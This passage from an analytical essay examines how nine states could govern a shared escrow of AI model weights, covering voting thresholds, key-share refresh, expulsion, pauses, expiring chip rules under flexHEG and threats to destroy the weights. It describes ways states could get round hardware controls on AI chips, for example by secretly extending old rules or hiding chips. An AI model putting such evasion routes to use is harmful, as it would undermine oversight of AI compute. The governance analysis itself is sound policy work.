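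Even if admitting a member takes seven votes, with or without key shares, states can unknowingly vote away their power to block a release, because a new member affects every later decision. Suppose five states want a release and two others oppose it, but the two agree to admit two newcomers who seem neutral. If the newcomers turn out to be allies of the five and the release threshold is still seven, they and the five can approve the release without the two opponents.

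The members can prevent this by raising the release threshold by one for each newcomer. The proportional rule does this for the first four newcomers because it rounds up. With the illustrative error rates used throughout, the choice looks like this:

| Rule | Members needed to block a release | Wrongful approval | Wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9, before any admission | 3 | 0.0003% | 26% |
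| 7 of 11 | 5 | 0.002% | 5% |
| 9 of 11 | 3 | 0.000005% | 38% |

Raising the threshold keeps the blocking group at three, but makes justified releases harder to approve. That seems acceptable with two newcomers. With nine newcomers and a 16-of-18 rule, the members would block 73 per cent of justified releases, so a large escrow would have to accept a bigger blocking group. If the threshold applies to key shares, at least three old holders also have to erase their shares.

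### Quick repair without easy capture

Low thresholds would allow quick repair after a theft and make it easier for new states to join, but would also make the escrow easier to capture. The states can avoid much of this conflict by treating refreshing the key shares separately from changing the membership. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division in a system where a changing committee shares a key, with one process for changing the committee and threshold and another for updating the shares.

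A refresh gives nobody an additional vote or share, so the states have little reason to vote on each one. They could agree on a monthly timetable in advance and let any state call an extra refresh after a suspected theft. Seven states would still have to take part, but their officials could follow a procedure without consulting a cabinet. If absences and errors made one attempt fail 26 per cent of the time, two independent attempts would both fail about 7 per cent of the time.

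The nine states can keep the key secret from six dishonest members, but three states could still stop a refresh by refusing to take part. The 1995 protocol avoids this by assuming that fewer than half the servers are dishonest and that the rest are enough to recover the secret. For nine states, that would mean a threshold of five at most. Sharma and Srivastava likewise assume at least twice as many servers as the threshold for their restart procedure, so a threshold of seven would require at least 14 states.

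This weakness is probably tolerable. While a thief has only one share, a refresh that takes a week is much better than letting five states hand out shares in an emergency. The case for speed is stronger if the thief has five or six shares, but by then the states may have to consider destroying the escrow.

Members could also misuse a routine refresh to remove someone. If seven states refreshed without the other two, the two would hold only old shares and could no longer help with a release. The seven would then hold a seven-of-seven key, which any one of them could destroy. The rules should treat a refresh that deliberately leaves out a member as an expulsion. If a member was merely absent, a method from Herzberg and colleagues can restore its missing share without showing it to anyone else.

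### Access without a vote or a share

Many countries might want to use the model without having a say in its release. The states could admit them as associate members, with a standing quota of queries but no vote and no key share. PIVOT's clients similarly get answers computed with a shared key without holding any part of it.

Five votes seem enough to admit an associate, the same number as for a hospital. Admitting a hundred associates would not bring any group closer to the seven votes needed for a release, although the limit on combined queries would have to cover them too. The escrow could admit new states as associates first, then consider giving them a share after several years.

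The drawback is that an associate has little protection against losing access. Five full members could suspend it, and it could not vote on the suspension. A country that joined because of the June 2026 cut-off might reasonably see this as trading dependence on one government for dependence on nine. That is still an improvement because no single government could end its access by vote, although the machine's host could switch the machine off.

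Giving associates a vote on queries would protect them better, but it is safe only if those votes count only towards queries. If they also counted towards software updates or the appointment of a custodian, five states could admit enough associates to take control of the device.

### Expulsion

Expelling opponents can have the same effect as admitting allies. Suppose an escrow has nine members, any five can expel another, and a release requires seven-ninths of the membership. After three expulsions, six members remain and the release threshold has fallen from seven to five, so the five states that voted for the expulsions can release the weights. A fixed threshold of seven prevents this, but is more vulnerable than a proportional one to the admission of allies.

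| Release rule | Admissions alone | Expulsions alone | Fewest changes of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 votes | 2 | Never enough | 2 admissions |
| Seven-ninths of members, rounded up | 9 | 3 | 3 expulsions |
| Whichever of the two is higher | 9 | Never enough | 2 expulsions and 2 admissions |

Using the higher of the two thresholds is an easy improvement, but five states could still replace two opponents with two allies, so expulsion should take seven votes as well. But a state facing expulsion would presumably vote against it, and would then need the support of only two other states to stay. This could leave the rest stuck with a member that leaks its shares or sells access to its quota.

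Suspension could deal with some of these cases. The rules could let five states suspend a member's vote on release while keeping the threshold at seven, which can only make a release harder. But five states could then block every release by suspending three members, so the rules should allow only one suspension at a time and end it automatically after a few months.

Removing a key share requires resharing the key, which is harder than removing a vote from a device's list. Herzberg and colleagues assume that administrators can reboot a hacked server and trust it again. Wong and colleagues allow for holders that the group must remove permanently, which is closer to the case of a hostile government. The other eight states would create new shares for themselves, send none to the expelled state, and rely on at least three of the eight to erase their old shares.

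They would also have to choose a new threshold. If they kept it at seven, any two of the eight could block a release, and the chance of wrongful blocking would rise to 50 per cent on the illustrative figures. Lowering it to six would reduce that chance to 20 per cent but make a wrongful release about eight times as likely. Admitting a replacement would avoid this choice, provided the same seven states approved both changes together and knew who the replacement would be.

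## Should stopping or destroying be easier than releasing?

Under the seven-vote rule, any three of the nine states can stop a release by refusing to approve it. Once a machine is answering queries, refusal no longer helps, and the states have to suspend a user, pause the whole service or destroy the weights.

| Action | What it stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | One request | The requester asks again and gets enough votes |
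| Suspending | One user's queries | Members restore the user's access |
| Pausing | Everyone's queries | The pause runs out, or members vote to resume |
| Destroying | All future use | It doesn't, unless a copy survives |

A suspension or a pause has to be carried out by a device or custodian, so neither would affect seven states that combined their key shares somewhere else.

### The case for an easy pause

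A needless pause of a few hours usually does little harm, and a thief may need less time than that to copy the weights. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 thefts and failures on blockchains and checked the timing of 52 emergency responses. When a fixed set of key holders could act, they typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes open to all token holders took days or weeks. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses that an emergency response might have reduced, so these powers are mostly worth having for rare disasters.

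At those speeds, even the fastest group would often respond just after the weights had gone. The one-gigabyte-a-day cable suggested earlier would do more good than a fast vote. About 60 megabytes, or 0.003 per cent of the weights, would leave during a 90-minute response, and 0.35 per cent would leave during a week of argument. The cable doesn't help much if someone is using the model's answers to attack a hospital network, because a few kilobytes of text may be enough.

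The earlier illustrative error rates, including the higher one for emergencies at night, show what each extra signature would do.

| States needed to pause | False alarms that stop the service | Real emergencies missed | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.00005% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% | 27% |

If any of the nine states can pause the service alone, a single state's overreaction is enough to cause a needless pause. At the daytime rates, and if false alarms and real emergencies are equally common, requiring three states to agree is best when a needless pause does between about 0.2 and 6 per cent as much damage as a missed emergency. If it does less, one or two states should be enough.

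Suspending one user is often better than pausing everyone. Elem and Talmon found that narrow measures, such as freezing one account, contained the damage at least as often as shutting down a whole system, and were slightly faster. This evidence is fairly weak, because responders presumably chose narrow measures when they thought those would work.

In Relay, a system for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, any one member of the Security Council can suspend an approved withdrawer (an account or program that can authorise withdrawals). Restoring the withdrawer takes a separate governance decision, and changing the council's membership takes a supermajority. The council cannot take users' money, which limits what a rogue member could gain.

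However, Relay's withdrawals currently pass through one program. If that program is the only approved withdrawer, suspending it stops all new withdrawals. An escrow would have the same problem if a health ministry sent every hospital's queries through one account, because a vote to suspend that account could cut off the whole country.

### Pausing for leverage

A state could pause the service during an epidemic and offer to restore it in return for a trade concession. A state with its own models at home would lose almost nothing from the pause.

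Developers argued about a similar danger on OpenZeppelin's forum, in a thread titled *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* One developer's teammate had proposed letting a single signer pause a program, because emergencies call for a quick response. The developer objected that an attacker could time a pause to hurt a particular party, and preferred requiring two signatures and keeping two signers always on call. Another suggested letting anyone pause but requiring two signatures to resume, so that the others could undo a rogue member's pause.

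That compromise works only if the rogue member can't pause again straight away. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* prevents this by letting a committee pause each program assigned to it only once. The committee then needs a full vote of token holders to regain the power. It can't choose the length of the pause, which is currently 21 days. That allows for two votes in a row (about ten days), a four-day wait and a week for analysis. The committee also loses its power to pause if it doesn't send a signal at least once a year.

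A twenty-one-day pause would be too long for a hospital service. If each of the nine states could order one a year, three hostile states could close the escrow for nine weeks. With three-day pauses they could close it for nine days, and the other states would still have time to vote on each pause.

Extending a pause should take more votes than starting one. *LIP-28*, which sets out Lido's rules for governance disputes, lets five of six committee members make an existing pause indefinite, but only during such a dispute. Three of those six members could start a short pause. In the escrow, five states could extend a three-day pause or end it early.

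Letting five of the nine states end a suspension early resembles the Minuteman system, in which several launch crews can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. But the crews are carrying out the president's order, and the states have no authority above them. Their earlier vote to approve access could take the place of that order. If five states approved a hospital's access, it seems reasonable that five could restore it.

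The five states that vote to end a pause might be the ones it was meant to stop. Lido lets any member of another committee halt deposits, so that one honest participant can protect users against a colluding supermajority. That protection would do little if the supermajority could lift the halt at once. Five states should therefore be able to end a pause on queries early, but a pause on something irreversible, such as an approved release, should run its full three days. The delay would give the objecting state time to present its evidence and perhaps change a vote.

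How hard it is to restart the service depends on whether the machine keeps the key in memory when it pauses. If it does, five votes can restart it. If it wipes the key, seven states have to send their shares again, and any three can keep the service closed by refusing. Wiping is still the right response when someone may be tampering with the machine. A power cut would also erase the key and let three states refuse, so allowing three to order a wipe gives them little new power.

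No voting rule can stop the host country from cutting off the electricity. A second machine elsewhere would keep the service running but give thieves a second target.

### Rules that expire

A state can also stop a system by refusing to renew something the system needs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this problem for flexHEG, a technology that builds a processor into AI chips to enforce rules on what each chip may compute. New rules would reach the chips as signed software updates.

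In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip without valid rules locks down. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Unanimity is meant to prevent abuse. A majority that could change the rules might use them to slow down the type of chip or model that one rival relies on. But unanimity also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes longer as the group grows. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc and act as one approver.

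Expiry dates force owners to install new rules. Without expiry dates, an owner could prove that its chips had the latest version and then secretly go back to the old one. Even if the chips prevented that, a state could delay its own updates until the others had installed theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rules.

But expiry dates also let any approver pressure the others by refusing to sign new rules until they make concessions. Without new rules, every chip would eventually lock down. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips would gain even more, because it could disable everyone else's. Letting a majority extend the current rules takes this power away from any single state.

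Extensions can be abused too. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules after new evidence of danger, but a few secretly extend the old rules for some of their data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist.

One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but that makes it easier to shut the system down by refusing to sign. With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third. Now suppose seven of the nine states approve new software for the escrow's machine. At most two signers of a secret extension can have opposed the new software, so the rest must have signed both the software approval and the extension.

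| Votes needed to extend the old version | States that can force a shutdown by refusing | States that must sign both versions for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |

This supports the five-vote extension suggested earlier, because neither kind of abuse would then be easy. If one or two votes were enough, the states that lost the vote on the new software could keep the old version running by themselves.

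Aarne and Petrie also offer two technical remedies. Chips could report which version they are running and block any return to an older one, although a state might claim that some chips had gone missing and move them to a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key in a device that numbers every signature and won't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this device to further research. This problem is smaller for an escrow with a single machine at a neutral site, because inspectors can check what that machine is running.

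If the rules expire anyway, the chips could revert to a permanent baseline, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The baseline would be more restrictive than the normal rules but would always allow small computations, and it might also let people keep running models the approvers had confirmed as safe. Such a baseline would make an extension mechanism less necessary, but it would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto on purpose, so that AI research could continue only if every major power consented, while chips that run existing services would revert to the baseline.

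As a simpler fallback, an escrow machine could keep answering each member's ordinary quota of queries after its software expired, but accept no new grants. A state that refused to renew the software would then have much less leverage over the others' hospitals. Any known flaw in the software would remain, so the states would still need a way to pause the machine.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss replacing unanimity with a k-of-n vote. They write that a major state would want at least n − k votes so that it could block new rules by itself, but blocking takes n − k + 1. In the escrow, that is three votes, not the two their formula gives. They expect major states to bargain for a veto in any case, so they concentrate on unanimity.

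### What destruction adds to refusal

Three states can already block a release by refusing, so erasing their shares helps only if they might lose control of them. An invading army, a thief or a new government could use a share that its present holder would have withheld. If six states want a release and are threatening the other three, the three can erase their shares. The six then can't get the weights by threatening or invading them, provided nobody has a copy of the erased shares.

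The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a similar precaution. Some US nuclear weapons have a system that lets people disable a warhead without an explosion. Some also have one that automatically damages critical parts if it senses unauthorised access. A launch needs the president's order, but the automatic system activates without a human decision.

A government that disables a warhead loses one of its many weapons, but destroying the escrow would take the only copy from all nine states. Disabling a warhead is more like erasing the key in the escrow machine's memory. The machine could erase this key automatically when it detected tampering, and seven states could load it again after an inspection. This would protect against theft without permanently ending anyone's access, so erasing the key doesn't need a vote.

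### Destruction as a threat

Under the n + 1 rule, a key split seven-of-nine lets any three states destroy the model. Doing so would end every member's guaranteed access, and the three could demand concessions by threatening to destroy it.

The threat is most believable from states that would lose least by carrying it out. A state with leading AI companies could probably manage without the escrow, while one that relied on it for its health service would be hurting itself. This is a serious problem for an escrow meant to protect the weaker members.

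MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lender now called Sky, once gave a minority of its token holders a comparable power. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, they could close the system if a malicious majority took control or someone found a critical flaw. To do so, they had to give up a minimum number of tokens, which they could not get back even if the shutdown failed.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* examines whether the price of triggering a shutdown was high enough. The minimum was 150,000 tokens, worth $225 million at the assumed price. An attacker could borrow other tokens, sell them, trigger a shutdown and buy them back after their price fell. Under the paper's assumptions, this would earn at most about $157 million, so the attacker would lose at least about $68 million overall. A lower minimum might have made the attack profitable, but a higher one might have made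 a genuine shutdown impossible.

The same analysis notes that a state-backed attacker might not care about the cost, and suggests that the community consider disabling the mechanism. Sky has since deprecated it. Every member of the escrow is a state, so the threat of losing a deposit probably wouldn't deter the members most likely to destroy their shares.

MakerDAO's majority could also disarm the mechanism if it saw a minority gathering tokens. The other members of an escrow couldn't do this to three determined states, because removing them from the key would take seven old shares and the others have only six.

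A milder option is to let the minority delay decisions instead of ending the system. MakerDAO considered a program that would have done this during a governance attack, but a later reform made it obsolete. For the escrow, a temporary pause would serve the same purpose and be much less useful for blackmail.

### Making destruction harder

The states could seal each share in a device that has no delete command and uses the share only with its holder's approval. A state could then refuse to take part but couldn't erase its share through the device's controls, so the share would still be there if a new government changed its mind.

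The holder could still smash the device. Tamper protection makes destruction easier, because opening the device erases its secrets. Without it, the holder might be able to extract the share and keep a copy. Moving the devices to another country's vault would only give that country the chance to destroy or attack them.

Sealed shares would also interfere with re-keying, which relies on at least three states erasing their old shares. The devices would therefore need a way to delete old shares after the members had confirmed that the new ones worked. Attackers could target this deletion rule too, so deleting shares should require as many votes as a release.

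A second escrow would help only if different members ran it. If the same nine states held both sets of shares, the same three could erase both. If nine other states kept another copy of the weights under their own seven-of-nine key, destroying both copies would take six states, three from each group. But seven states in either group could release the model, and the other group couldn't stop them. On the illustrative figures, the chance of a wrongful release would roughly double, to about 0.0006 per cent. That is still small, but the first nine states would have to trust governments whose decisions they couldn't vote on.

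If a depositary held two backup shares, as described earlier, the original nine would keep the vote. States would have to decide whether they were more afraid of a dishonest depositary or of three members willing to destroy the model.

### Checking that the weights are gone

Erasing an encryption key takes a fraction of a second, however large the encrypted file is. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this cryptographic erase. Owners can rely on it only if they encrypted all the data before storing it and they erase every copy of the key. The draft warns that someone might later use a key kept outside the storage device, for backup or escrow, to recover the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final guidelines in September 2025.

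The nine states would find it hard to check the second condition. A state could claim to have erased its share and secretly keep it. If three states did this, the other six couldn't test the claim, since six shares aren't enough to recover the key. The three could later recover it with any four of the others.

A public ceremony would help a little. Witnesses could compare the share with a fingerprint published when the escrow began, then watch its holder destroy the device containing it. This would show that the holder had destroyed a genuine share, but not that it was the only copy.

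The quantum shares mentioned earlier could eventually do better. In the scheme by Bartusek and Raizes, the dealer who created the shares does the checking. Kalai and Raizes define a version in which anyone could do it, which would suit governments that have no dealer they all trust. Neither scheme could show that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

The developer is the most likely to have kept a copy, because it had the weights in plaintext before depositing them. For the same reason, a model deposited after training fails NIST's first condition. If the developer still has a copy, destroying the escrowed weights takes the model away from everyone else. The other states would again depend on one company and its government. That government might welcome this result, and with two allies it could bring it about.

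Inspectors could watch the developer delete its files, but they couldn't search everywhere someone might have hidden a drive. Model locking would leave fewer copies to find, but the developer's authorised chips would have to lose their keys too.
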